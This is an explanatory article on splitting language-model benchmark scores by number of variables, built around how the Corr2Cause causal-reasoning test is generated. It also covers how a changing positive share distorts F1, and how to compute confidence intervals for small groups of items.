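# Splitting benchmark scores by problem complexity: how the reasoning accuracy of language models falls as variables are added

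## Why one benchmark score is split into groups

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, the result is usually one number, the percentage of problems the model solved. Disaggregation means splitting that number into separate scores for groups of problems, to show where a model fails. Reasoning tests often group problems by the form of the question or by size, which is commonly measured by the number of variables, written N.

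Evaluators usually mark a system's answer to each problem, or item, in a benchmark, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and then combine the marks into an overall score such as percentage accuracy (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*). That score depends on both the model and the items the benchmark happens to contain.

In an invented example, two models take a test of 100 items, with 20 at each value of N from 2 to 6. The items need a worked-out answer, so a guess is almost never right.

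| N | Items | Model 1 correct | Model 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both models score 80%, but their accuracy curves, which plot score against problem size, differ. Model 1 has a flat curve and makes errors at every size, perhaps because it misreads one question in five. Model 2 is nearly perfect up to five variables and then drops from 90% to 10%. A fall from high accuracy to near-zero or chance-level accuracy over a small range of sizes is called a collapse. Model 2 is therefore the better choice for three-variable problems but a poor one for six-variable problems.

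The tie also depends on how many items the test has at each size. If it had 10 items at each of the four smaller sizes and 60 at N = 6, Model 1 would still score 80%, but Model 2 would score 45%. Burnell and colleagues make the same point about a system that classified faces as male or female. It was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would have scored higher on a test made up entirely of light-skinned faces.

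### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Many reasoning tests accept only yes or no as an answer, and on these tests even the accuracy within a group can mislead. Suppose a group has 100 items, the correct answer to 20 of them is yes, and a model answers as follows.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct answer is no | 12 | 68 | 80 |
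| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

- Positive share is the fraction of items whose correct answer is yes: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Accuracy is the fraction of all answers that are right: 12 + 68 = 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Recall is the fraction of true yes items that the model found: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- Precision is the fraction of the model's yes answers that are right: 12 of 24, or 50%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 55%.

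A program that always answered no would also reach 80% accuracy on this group. Its recall would be zero and so, by convention, would its F1. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of yes-or-no causal questions on which the result is similar. Always answering no gave an accuracy of 84.77% and an F1 of 0, while GPT-4 had a lower accuracy, 64.60%, but an F1 of 29.08%.

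A model can also get a misleadingly high F1 by answering yes to everything. In the same comparison, GPT-3 Curie, an older model, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.23%, exactly the share of positive examples, which means it answered yes every time. Its F1 was 26.43%, not far below GPT-4's.

Which of these measures matters most depends on the use. In *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators of AI systems, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer who fears missing strong candidates would put recall first, while one who wants to keep out unqualified candidates would put precision first.

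### Reasoning models and written working

A language model can answer straight away or write out intermediate steps first. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) trace the second approach to chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. The user puts a few worked solutions before the question, and the model imitates them by writing out its own working before it answers. Developers have since trained language models, called reasoning models, to write long working before they answer, with or without examples to copy.

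Users of most reasoning models can also adjust how much working the model does, a setting called reasoning effort. The International Network advises evaluators to report this setting with the results, because more effort generally improves performance and costs more. Larger problems usually take more steps, so a setting that allows plenty of working at N = 3 may allow barely enough at N = 6. This makes accuracy curves from different settings hard to compare.

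### Causal vocabulary in three variables

The running example is a causal test, and three variables, A, B and C, are enough to introduce its vocabulary. Two variables correlate when knowing the value of one gives information about the value of the other, and they are independent when it gives none. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

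In a three-variable example, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. To infer causes from these facts, we must assume that no hidden fourth variable influences the other three, and that the only independencies in the data are those the graph implies (called faithfulness). Since A and B are independent, no arrow joins them. A and C correlate, and their connection cannot run through B without an arrow between A and B, so an arrow must join A and C directly. The same goes for B and C. Each of these two arrows can point either way, which gives four combinations.

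| Graph | Role of C | Relation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | C lies on the way from A to B (a mediator) | They correlate |
| A ← C ← B | C lies on the way from B to A (a mediator) | They correlate |
| A ← C → B | C is a common cause (a confounder) | They correlate |
| A → C ← B | C is a common effect (a collider) | They are independent |

Only the last graph fits, so C is a collider. The total of two dice is also a collider. Each die correlates with the total, but the dice are independent of each other until the total is known. For example, if the total is 7 and one die shows 2, the other must show 5.

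A different third statement gives a less definite result. Suppose that A and B correlate but become independent once C is known. This rules out the collider graph, for the reason the dice illustrate, but the other three graphs fit equally well. No further correlations among A, B and C could separate them. Graphs that imply the same independencies form an equivalence class. As Jin and colleagues explain, two graphs belong to the same class when they have the same connections, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and the same colliders whose two causes are not connected to each other.

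A summary graph, technically called a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), represents an equivalence class. It has an arrow wherever an edge points the same way in every graph in the class and a plain line wherever the direction varies. The collider is the only graph in its class, so its summary graph keeps both arrows, A → C ← B. The summary graph for the class of three is A — C — B.

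This makes a yes-or-no causal question answerable. In the collider case, "A directly causes C" follows from the correlations. In the class of three, the claim is true of one graph and false of the other two, so it does not follow, and the correct answer is no. The hypothesis form is the kind of claim being tested, such as "A directly causes C" or "A and B have a common effect". Either form can be used with any number of variables (N), but the work needed to answer grows quickly with N. Three variables make 3 pairs to check for a connection, and six make 15.

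### From counting steps to reporting breakdowns

Researchers split reasoning scores by problem size before anyone did so for causal questions, and they first measured size by the number of steps. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models could work out how two characters in a short story about an invented family were related. For example, working out that Jim is Bob's grandfather takes two facts, that Alice is Bob's mother and that Jim is Alice's father. The researchers trained models on stories with two and three facts, or with two to four, and tested them on stories with two to ten, using 100 stories at each length. Every model got steadily worse as the number of facts increased.

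Sinha and colleagues also tested people. Crowd workers under time pressure were right more than 70% of the time on stories of up to three facts and 40 to 50% of the time on longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example. People's accuracy can therefore also fall as facts are added, though time and care removed the drop.

In a second experiment, one model received the family relations as a graph instead of a story, and it did much better than the models that had to read. But when the researchers reused the wordings of the training stories in the test stories, the reading models did almost as well as the graph model, so much of their trouble had been with unfamiliar sentences. The split by length showed where the models failed, but finding the cause took a separate experiment. CLUTRR has remained hard in its text form. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026)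 reports scores of 57.6 to 61.9% for GPT-4o and 73.2% for the best frontier reasoning model.

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) labelled every question in their RuleTaker test with the number of inference steps it needed. Each question gives facts and rules in plain English and a statement to judge true or false. Given that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, "Bob is green" takes two steps. A zero-step question only requires looking up a fact. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two copies of the same model whose training questions differed in their maximum number of steps.

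| Steps needed | Questions | Trained on up to 2 steps | Trained on up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| All | 20,192 | 83.9 | 98.9 |

The model scored 83.9% overall but got most five-step questions wrong. The mix of questions raised the overall score, because lookup questions were three times as common as five-step ones. If every depth counted equally, the average would be about 75%. The last column gives a reason not to read too much into the fall in accuracy. Training on questions one step deeper almost eliminated it, even at four and five steps, which neither copy of the model had trained on.

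The 37.2% is also odd because it is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Clark and colleagues explain a similar result for a copy trained only on lookup questions. That copy had learned to call every statement false unless the text contained it word for word, but most of the deep questions were about statements that could be proved true. The copy with two-step training may have retained the same tendency.

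These were choices by individual research groups, and most papers kept reporting averages. In April 2023, Burnell and colleagues called in *Science* for researchers in general to break scores down by any problem feature shown or suspected to affect performance. They cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They also recommended that benchmark designers vary these features systematically and label each item with them, and that researchers release the result for every item, with its labels, so that others can form their own groups.

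Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that splitting scores has drawbacks. Labelling items is slow, although a computer-generated test largely avoids this work because the program sets the N of every item it makes. Small groups are a harder problem because their scores are less precise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. For 16 right out of 20, the size of one group in the invented test above, a standard calculation gives roughly 58% to 92%. Someone who splits a benchmark into enough small groups will find a low score by chance. Burnell and colleagues suggest choosing the features in advance where possible, using many varied items, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

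Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, liken a benchmark average on its own to an exam average with no record of the results for each question, and have started a public repository of item-level results called OpenEval. Official guidance is more cautious. The International Network calls summary statistics insufficient on their own and tells evaluators to keep full logs. ISED Canada's proposed minimum covers the purpose of the test, its method, the model's settings, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest, but does not require scores to be broken down by type of problem. The department also advises against publishing whole test sets, because developers may then train models on them. This advice conflicts with the wish to make every item public. Generated tests ease the conflict somewhat, since their makers can produce fresh items.

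Some breakdowns don't isolate a single feature. In *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted fifteen existing data sets, including RuleTaker and CLUTRR, by type of reasoning. The three early models they analysed most closely did best on deduction, which applies given rules, and mostly struggled with induction, which infers a rule from examples. But each type came from different data sets, which also differed in wording and difficulty, so the gap may come as much from the data sets as from the type of reasoning.

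A generated causal test offers more control, because the sentence templates stay the same while the variables and the claim change. Jin and colleagues reported separate scores for six causal relations on Corr2Cause. Sgouritsa and colleagues later grouped the answers of one model, Google's PaLM 2, in a 2024 paper, first by four hypothesis forms and then by the number of variables, from two to six.

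## How a causal test with a set number of variables is built

A computer program generated every item in Corr2Cause, starting from the number of variables, N, which ranges from 2 to 6. For each N, the program listed the possible causal graphs, worked out the independencies each graph implies, and grouped the graphs into equivalence classes. It then made six claims about every pair of variables, labeled each claim yes or no, and turned the results into text. Each item has a premise, which lists the correlations and independencies, and a hypothesis, which is the claim to judge. The model being tested sees only this text and has to use it to reason about the underlying graph.

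### Listing the graphs

Jin and colleagues ruled out cycles by numbering the variables and allowing arrows only from a lower number to a higher one. Three variables have three possible arrows (1 → 2, 1 → 3 and 2 → 3), and each is either present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 graphs. N variables have N(N − 1)/2 possible arrows, so six variables have 15 possible arrows and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 graphs.

Many of these graphs have the same shape and differ only in which variable is in which position. For example, in each of the three graphs with a single arrow, one variable causes another and the third is unconnected. The program kept one graph of each shape. At N = 3 this leaves six: no arrows, one arrow, a chain, a common cause, a common effect, and all three arrows. At N = 6 it leaves 5,984, which matches the count for graphs with unnamed variables in MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph*.

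There would be far more graphs if the variables kept their names. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 25 for three named variables and 3,781,503 for six. Dropping the repeats is reasonable because renaming the variables doesn't change which conclusions follow. But each causal structure then appears in Corr2Cause with only one assignment of letters, and a model's answers may depend on the letters. To check for this, Jin and colleagues made a second copy of the test with the alphabet reversed, so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y.

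### Deriving the independencies

The program next derived the independencies in each graph with a rule called d-separation. Under this rule, two variables are independent when every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. A mediator or a common cause blocks a path when its value is known. A collider blocks a path only while its own value and the values of all its direct and indirect effects are unknown.

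The effects of a collider matter because they carry information about it. In the example of two dice and their total, someone who learns only that the total is even still learns that the dice are either both odd or both even.

The first worked example has four variables and the arrows A → C, B → C and C → D. Four variables make six pairs. For each pair, the other two variables may both be unknown, either one may be known, or both may be known, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible checks. On this graph, five of them find an independence:

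- A and B are independent when nothing else is known.
- A and D are independent given C, and also given B and C together.
- B and D are independent given C, and also given A and C together.

A and B become dependent when C or D is known, because C is a collider between them and D is an effect of C. For N variables, there are N(N − 1)/2 × 2^(N−2) possible independence checks, which is the number of pairs times the number of ways to choose which of the other variables are known.

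The program then grouped graphs with the same list of independencies, which turned the 5,984 graphs at N = 6 into 2,207 equivalence classes. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes for up to ten named variables and found that a class most often has one member. The largest class contains the graphs in which every pair of variables is connected. These graphs have no independencies, and each ordering of the variables gives a different one, so with six named variables the class contains 6! = 720 graphs.

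### Working back with the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the standard method for deriving a summary graph from independencies. It relies on the two assumptions already described, no hidden causes and faithfulness. Corr2Cause items satisfy both by design, since each premise describes a closed system of variables and gives all the statistical relations among them.

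The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a plain line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or given some other variables. The lines that remain are called the skeleton.
3. Find every trio in which two unconnected variables both have a line to a third. If the third variable is not among those that had to be known to make the other two independent, it is a collider, and both lines become arrows pointing at it.
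4. Turn a remaining line into an arrow if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Repeat until nothing changes.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) adds a last step for Corr2Cause that checks whether the claim holds in every graph the result represents.

**In the first example, every arrow is fixed.** The premise gives the independencies listed above for A, B, C and D, and no others. Step 1 draws six lines. Step 2 removes the line between A and B, because they are independent, and the lines joining D to A and B, because D is independent of both given C. This leaves the lines joining C to A, B and D.

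Step 3 has three trios to examine, all with C in the middle. A and B were independent when C was not known, so C is a collider between them, which gives A → C and B → C. A and D were independent only once C was known, as were B and D, so C is not a collider for either pair.

Only the line between C and D still has no direction. If it pointed from D to C, C would be a collider between A and D, which step 3 has ruled out, so the arrow must be C → D. The algorithm has recovered the original graph, which is the only member of its class.

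In the second example, the algorithm cannot fix the direction of any arrow. The example is the earlier case of three graphs that correlations cannot tell apart, but with B in the middle, so that A and C are independent given B. Step 1 draws three lines and step 2 removes A — C. In the only trio, A — B — C, B is not a collider, because A and C are independent only when B is known. Step 4 has no arrows to start from, so the algorithm stops with the summary graph A — B — C, which stands for A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C.

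The cycle rule in step 4 first matters with four variables. If the first example had an additional arrow from B to D, then A and D would be independent only given both B and C. The algorithm would find A → C and B → C in step 3 and C → D in step 4, as before, but the line between B and D would still have no direction. An arrow from D to B would complete the cycle B → C → D → B, so the arrow must run from B to D. The list of steps in Sgouritsa and colleagues includes the rule against new colliders but not the cycle rule, so it would leave this line undirected. Someone who followed the list exactly would reject the claim that B directly causes D, although the claim follows from the premise.

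A premise usually contains more information than the algorithm needs. One of the four-variable items on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, describes three independent causes, A, B and C, of a common effect, D. It gives two independencies for each pair of causes. For example, A and B are independent, and they are also independent given C. The first is enough to remove the line between A and B. The difficulty for a reader is finding the relevant statement among many similar ones, and the number of statements tends to grow with the number of variables.

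### Six claims about every pair

Jin and colleagues used a fixed sentence template for each of six hypothesis forms. They also wrote a second set of templates with the same meanings, to test whether models trained on the original sentences could handle different wording. The table shows both sets for the pair A and B.

| Hypothesis form | Original wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | A directly causes B | A directly affects B |
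| Child | B directly causes A | B directly affects A |
| Ancestor | A causes something else which causes B | A influences B through some mediator(s) |
| Descendant | B is a cause for A, but not a direct one | B influences A through some mediator(s) |
| Collider | There exists at least one collider (i.e., common effect) of A and B | A and B together cause some other variable(s) |
| Confounder | There exists at least one confounder (i.e., common cause) of A and B | Some variable(s) cause(s) both A and B |

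In the second wording, the parent and child forms use the same sentence with the letters swapped, and so do the ancestor and descendant forms. This leaves four kinds of sentence, so Sgouritsa and colleagues, who grouped items by the expression used, had four groups instead of six.

The original wording also contains accidental clues. Jin and colleagues looked for short phrases that tend to occur with one of the two answers. Two of the strongest, "a cause for" and "a direct one", come from the descendant template and tend to occur with "no". A model trained on the original items could learn to answer "no" whenever these phrases appear, without considering the graph.

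Each class has six claims for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so it produces 3N(N − 1) items, which is 18 at N = 3 and 90 at N = 6. All items from one class have the same premise.

The templates don't fully convey the definitions behind them. In the four-variable graph with the added arrow from B to D, B causes C and C causes D, so "B causes something else which causes D" is literally true. But Jin and colleagues exclude direct causes from the ancestor form, and B also causes D directly, so the correct answer under their definition is no.

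The common-cause form has a similar problem. In the first worked example, A causes C directly and causes D through C, so many people would call A a common cause of C and D. Jin and colleagues define a confounder as a variable with an arrow to each of the other two. A has no arrow to D, so the answer under that definition is no.

Later researchers have not always used the same definitions either. Jin and colleagues count any variable with arrows from both A and B as their collider, whether or not A and B are connected. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar count it only if A and B are not connected. In the graph with the additional arrow, B and C both have arrows to D, but B also causes C, so D is a collider of B and C under the first definition but not the second.

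Jin and colleagues prompted chat-style models with the premise, the hypothesis and a request for a yes or no, but no definitions. Some wrong answers may therefore come from an ordinary reading of the sentence rather than a failure to work out the graph. Such misreadings require an indirect route or a connection between two causes, so they become possible only as graphs gain variables and arrows.

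### When the answer is yes

The correct answer is yes only if the claim is true in every graph of the class. In the first worked example there is one graph to check, and 6 of the 36 claims are true in it:

- A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and C directly causes D.
- A and B each cause D indirectly.
- A and B have a common effect, C.

The second example has three graphs, and none of its 18 claims is true in all of them. The table shows five.

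| Claim | A → B → C | A ← B ← C | A ← B → C | True in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly causes B | true | false | false | 1 of 3 |
| B directly causes A | false | true | true | 2 of 3 |
| A causes C indirectly | true | false | false | 1 of 3 |
| A and C have a common cause | false | false | true | 1 of 3 |
| A and C have a common effect | false | false | false | 0 of 3 |

All five claims get the answer no. The correlations leave the first four undecided, including "A directly causes B", but rule out the last. The main version of Corr2Cause doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but Jin and colleagues also released a supplementary version with three labels: "entailment" for claims that are true in every graph of the class, "neutral" for claims true in only some, and "contradiction" for claims true in none. The labels on Hugging Face include the exact share of graphs in which the claim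 is true. In one six-variable item, "B directly affects E" is true in 67% of the graphs in its class, so its label is neutral. Under the main version's rule, the answer would be no.

The list of graphs ignores variable names, but the answers depend on them. With two variables, A → B and A ← B have the same shape, so the list includes only one of them. If the program had checked only that graph, the answer for "A directly causes B" would have been yes. But all 12 items at N = 2 have the answer no, so the program must have checked both directions.

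### What grows with N

The table gives the statistics that Jin and colleagues report for the current version of Corr2Cause, along with the number of possible independence checks from the formula above. Premise length is the average number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct graphs | 2 | 6 | 31 | 302 | 5,984 |
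| Equivalence classes | 2 | 5 | 20 | 142 | 2,207 |
| Graphs per class (average) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Claims per class | 6 | 18 | 36 | 60 | 90 |
| Items | 12 | 90 | 720 | 8,520 | 198,630 |
| Items in the test set | 6 | 48 | 72 | 514 | 522 |
| Premise length (tokens) | 31.5 | 52.0 | 104.0 | 212.6 | 434.5 |
| Possible independence checks | 1 | 6 | 24 | 80 | 240 |
| Positive share | 0% | 3.33% | 7.50% | 13.01% | 18.85% |

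From three variables to six, the number of claims per class rises fivefold and the premise becomes about eight times as long, while the number of possible checks rises 40-fold and the number of classes more than 400-fold. The number of classes is a poor measure of the difficulty of a single item, because a solver deals with one class at a time. The number of possible checks is closer to the work involved, but it is an upper limit, because one independence is enough to remove a line. With eight variables, there would be 1,792 possible checks.

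The positive share rises as well, which affects how scores at different values of N compare. At N = 3, 3.33% of 90 items is three items, and all three come from the class with a single collider, A → C ← B, where A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect. A likely reason for the rise is that larger graphs have more places for a collider, and colliders fix the first arrows. The number of possible trios grows from one with three variables to 20 with six. Claims that "at least one" common effect exists also become easier to satisfy, because more variables could be the effect. The rise doesn't seem to come from a growing proportion of classes with only one possible graph, since that proportion falls from 50% at N = 2 to about 29% at N = 6 in Gillispie and Perlman's counts, which use named variables.

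Corr2Cause items with more variables have longer premises and more possible checks, and are more likely to have the answer "yes", so a plot of accuracy against the number of variables (N) reflects several changes at once.

Six-variable items make up about 96% of the whole dataset. To keep them from dominating the test set, Jin and colleagues limited the test items at each size from four to six variables to 1,000 or 10% of the items, whichever was smaller. They divided the few items with two or three variables between the test set and the development set, which is used for choosing settings, and left none for training. Even so, the test set has 1,036 items with five or six variables and only 126 with two, three or four, so an overall score mostly reflects accuracy on the two largest sizes. The four-variable test items are also unrepresentative. Sgouritsa and colleagues found that none of them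 has the answer yes, although 7.5% of all four-variable items do.

The program can handle larger values of N, a constant that anyone can change in the code, but Jin and colleagues stopped at six to keep the dataset to a reasonable size. Gillispie and Perlman count 312,510,571 classes for seven named variables. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign seven names, so at least 62,000 classes would remain after removing repeats that differ only in naming. With 126 claims per class, the dataset would have at least 7.8 million items.

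A larger test has to use a sample instead of a full list. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) extends Corr2Cause to between 7 and 24 variables, with 1,000 test items at each size. The correct answer to every item is no, so the extension can show whether a model wrongly accepts claims that don't follow, but not whether it recognises claims that do.

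### Duplicates in the first version

The first version of the dataset, 1.0, had 415,944 items, according to the *Corr2cause* entry in TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets. This is twice the current total of 207,972. The program had made all six claims about each pair of variables in both orders, first as A and B, then as B and A, so every claim appeared twice.

Some duplicates had identical text. The parent form for A and B and the child form for B and A both produce "A directly causes B". Others had different text but the same meaning. Under the definitions, "A causes something else which causes B" and "A is a cause for B, but not a direct one" mean the same thing, as do the sentences about a common effect of "A and B" and of "B and A".

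For version 2.0, Jin and colleagues kept one copy of each identical pair. Where the text differed, they picked one of the two sentences at random. When duplicates were in different parts of the dataset, such as the training and development sets, they removed the copy from the development set, so the test and training sets lost only their internal duplicates. The share of positive items stayed the same, and the test set shrank from 2,246 items to 1,162.

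Jin and colleagues did not rerun their models on the new version because they expected almost no change in the results. That is reasonable for average scores, since removing one copy of nearly every item leaves the mix of items much the same. The duplicates matter more for the uncertainty of a score. If a model gives the same answer to both copies, the 2,246 items provide little more information than 1,162 would, and the correct margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as one calculated from 2,246 items. Scores for a single hypothesis form or value of N have the same problem and are based on fewer items.

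Published results come from both versions. Sgouritsa and colleagues used the 2,246-item test set, while Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used the one with 1,162 items.

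## How to score each group without being misled

A group's score depends on the model's ability, but also on how many items the group has, how many of them have the answer "yes", and which hypothesis forms they use. The last three can all change with N, so an accuracy curve can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning ability.

### Small groups

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, works well for small groups. For a group of n items (not variables) with a fraction p correct, its two limits are:

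(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. When every answer is correct, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). The Corr2Cause test set has six items with two variables, so a perfect score there gives a lower limit of 6/(6 + 3.84), or 61%. The table applies the formula to every size, first for a model that gets about 80% of answers right and then for a perfect score.

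| N | Test items | Correct answers | 95% interval | Lower limit if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 44% to 97% | 61% |
| 3 | 48 | 38 (79%) | 66% to 88% | 93% |
| 4 | 72 | 58 (81%) | 70% to 88% | 95% |
| 5 | 514 | 411 (80%) | 76% to 83% | 99% |
| 6 | 522 | 418 (80%) | 76% to 83% | 99% |

The more familiar textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails on groups this small. For six correct answers out of six it has no width, and for five out of six it runs from 54% to an impossible 113%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested the formula on simulated results with known true accuracies. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy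 only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For six out of six, the Bayesian interval runs from 59% to 99.6%. The researchers also point out that having many items in the whole benchmark does not justify using the textbook formula on its parts, because each part has its own accuracy and number of items.

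More recently, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of 15 to 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and also recommends the Wilson interval for items marked right or wrong. For groups of fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results. The accompanying software gives no statistics for groups of fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for the two-variable group.

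How much the interval matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Corr2Cause has only 12 two-variable items. Someone who wants to know a model's accuracy on those 12 can run them all and need not account for uncertainty from the choice of items. The wide interval applies to the broader claim that a model can handle two-variable causal questions.

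**Shared premises reduce the information further.** The 48 three-variable test items come from only five equivalence classes, so they have only five different premises. A model that misreads one premise may get many of the items that use it wrong. For tests like this, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and the clustered version accounts for how strongly results on related items move together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one.

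By a standard approximation, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent items, where m is the average number of items per premise and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items with the same premise. With 48 items and five premises, m is 9.6. An assumed correlation of 0.2 would multiply the variance by 2.7, so the 48 items would give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found in simulations that clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. With only five premises, listing the result for each is probably more useful than any single margin of error.

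Six hypothesis forms at five sizes make 30 groups, enough to make false alarms likely. If a model is equally accurate in all of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking unusual, at least one will look unusual about 79% of the time. For sets of comparisons, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval so that there is a 95% chance that every interval contains its true value. With 30 intervals, each needs a confidence level of 99.83%, which makes it roughly 1.6 times as wide as a 95% interval.

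### A changing positive share

F1 can change with N even if the model's ability doesn't. To see why, let π be the positive share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of no items that the model answers with yes. The model's answers then include three quantities that affect F1, each a fraction of the whole group:

- Correct yes answers: πr
- Missed yes items: π(1 − r)
- Wrong yes answers: (1 − π)f

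F1 equals twice the correct yes answers, divided by that same amount plus the missed yes items and the wrong yes answers. Substituting the three quantities gives:

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. The table applies the formula to an invented model with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% at every size. The positive shares come from the full Corr2Cause dataset, and the last row shows a group with equal numbers of yes and no items.

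| Group | Positive share | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3 | 3.33% | 36% | 49% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| N = 4 | 7.50% | 56% | 66% | 93.9% | 92.5% |
| N = 5 | 13.01% | 71% | 75% | 93.0% | 87.0% |
| N = 6 | 18.85% | 79% | 79% | 92.2% | 81.2% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 94% | 86% | 87.5% | 50% |

From three variables to six, F1 rises by 30 points and accuracy falls by two, although the model still answers yes to 80% of yes items and 5% of no items. At N = 3, there are 29 no items for every yes item, so the model gives an average of 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 wrong yes answers for every 0.8 correct ones, which lowers precision and F1. At N = 6, there are only about four no items for every yes item, so it gives only about 0.2 wrong yes answers for every 0.8 correct ones.

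The effect can also hide a real decline. If the same model's recall dropped from 80% at N = 3 to 60% at N = 6, its F1 would still rise, from 49% to 66%.

The ranking of two models can also change between groups. A second model with 95% recall and an 8% false-positive rate would have a lower F1 than the first at N = 3 (44% against 49%) but a higher one at N = 6 (83% against 79%). *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows such reversals and warns that researchers could choose the share of positive examples at which their own method wins.

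Recall and the false-positive rate are better for comparing sizes. Recall uses only the yes items and the false-positive rate uses only the no items, so neither is affected by the ratio of yes to no items. The two rates also distinguish models with similar F1 scores, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3 Curie on Corr2Cause. Curie always answered yes, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 100%. GPT-4 had a recall of 48%, and the precision and recall that Jin and colleagues report imply a false-positive rate of about 32%, so it could tell yes items from no items to some extent.

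A chart that needs a single number can use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the fraction of "no" items answered correctly. The invented model scores 87.5% at every size, GPT-4 scores about 58%, and any model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for this measure for choosing a language model to grade other models' output. It also explains that another common remedy, averaging the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no", doesn't solve the problem because both F1 scores still depend on the share of positive items.

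Another option is to reweight the items so that yes and no count equally in every group, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls prevalence calibration. The invented model would then have an F1 of 86% at every size. But the reweighted score can be very noisy. Among the 90 three-variable items, each of the three yes items would get a weight of 15 and each no item a weight of about 0.5, so one lucky guess on a yes item would count as much as 29 answers on no items.

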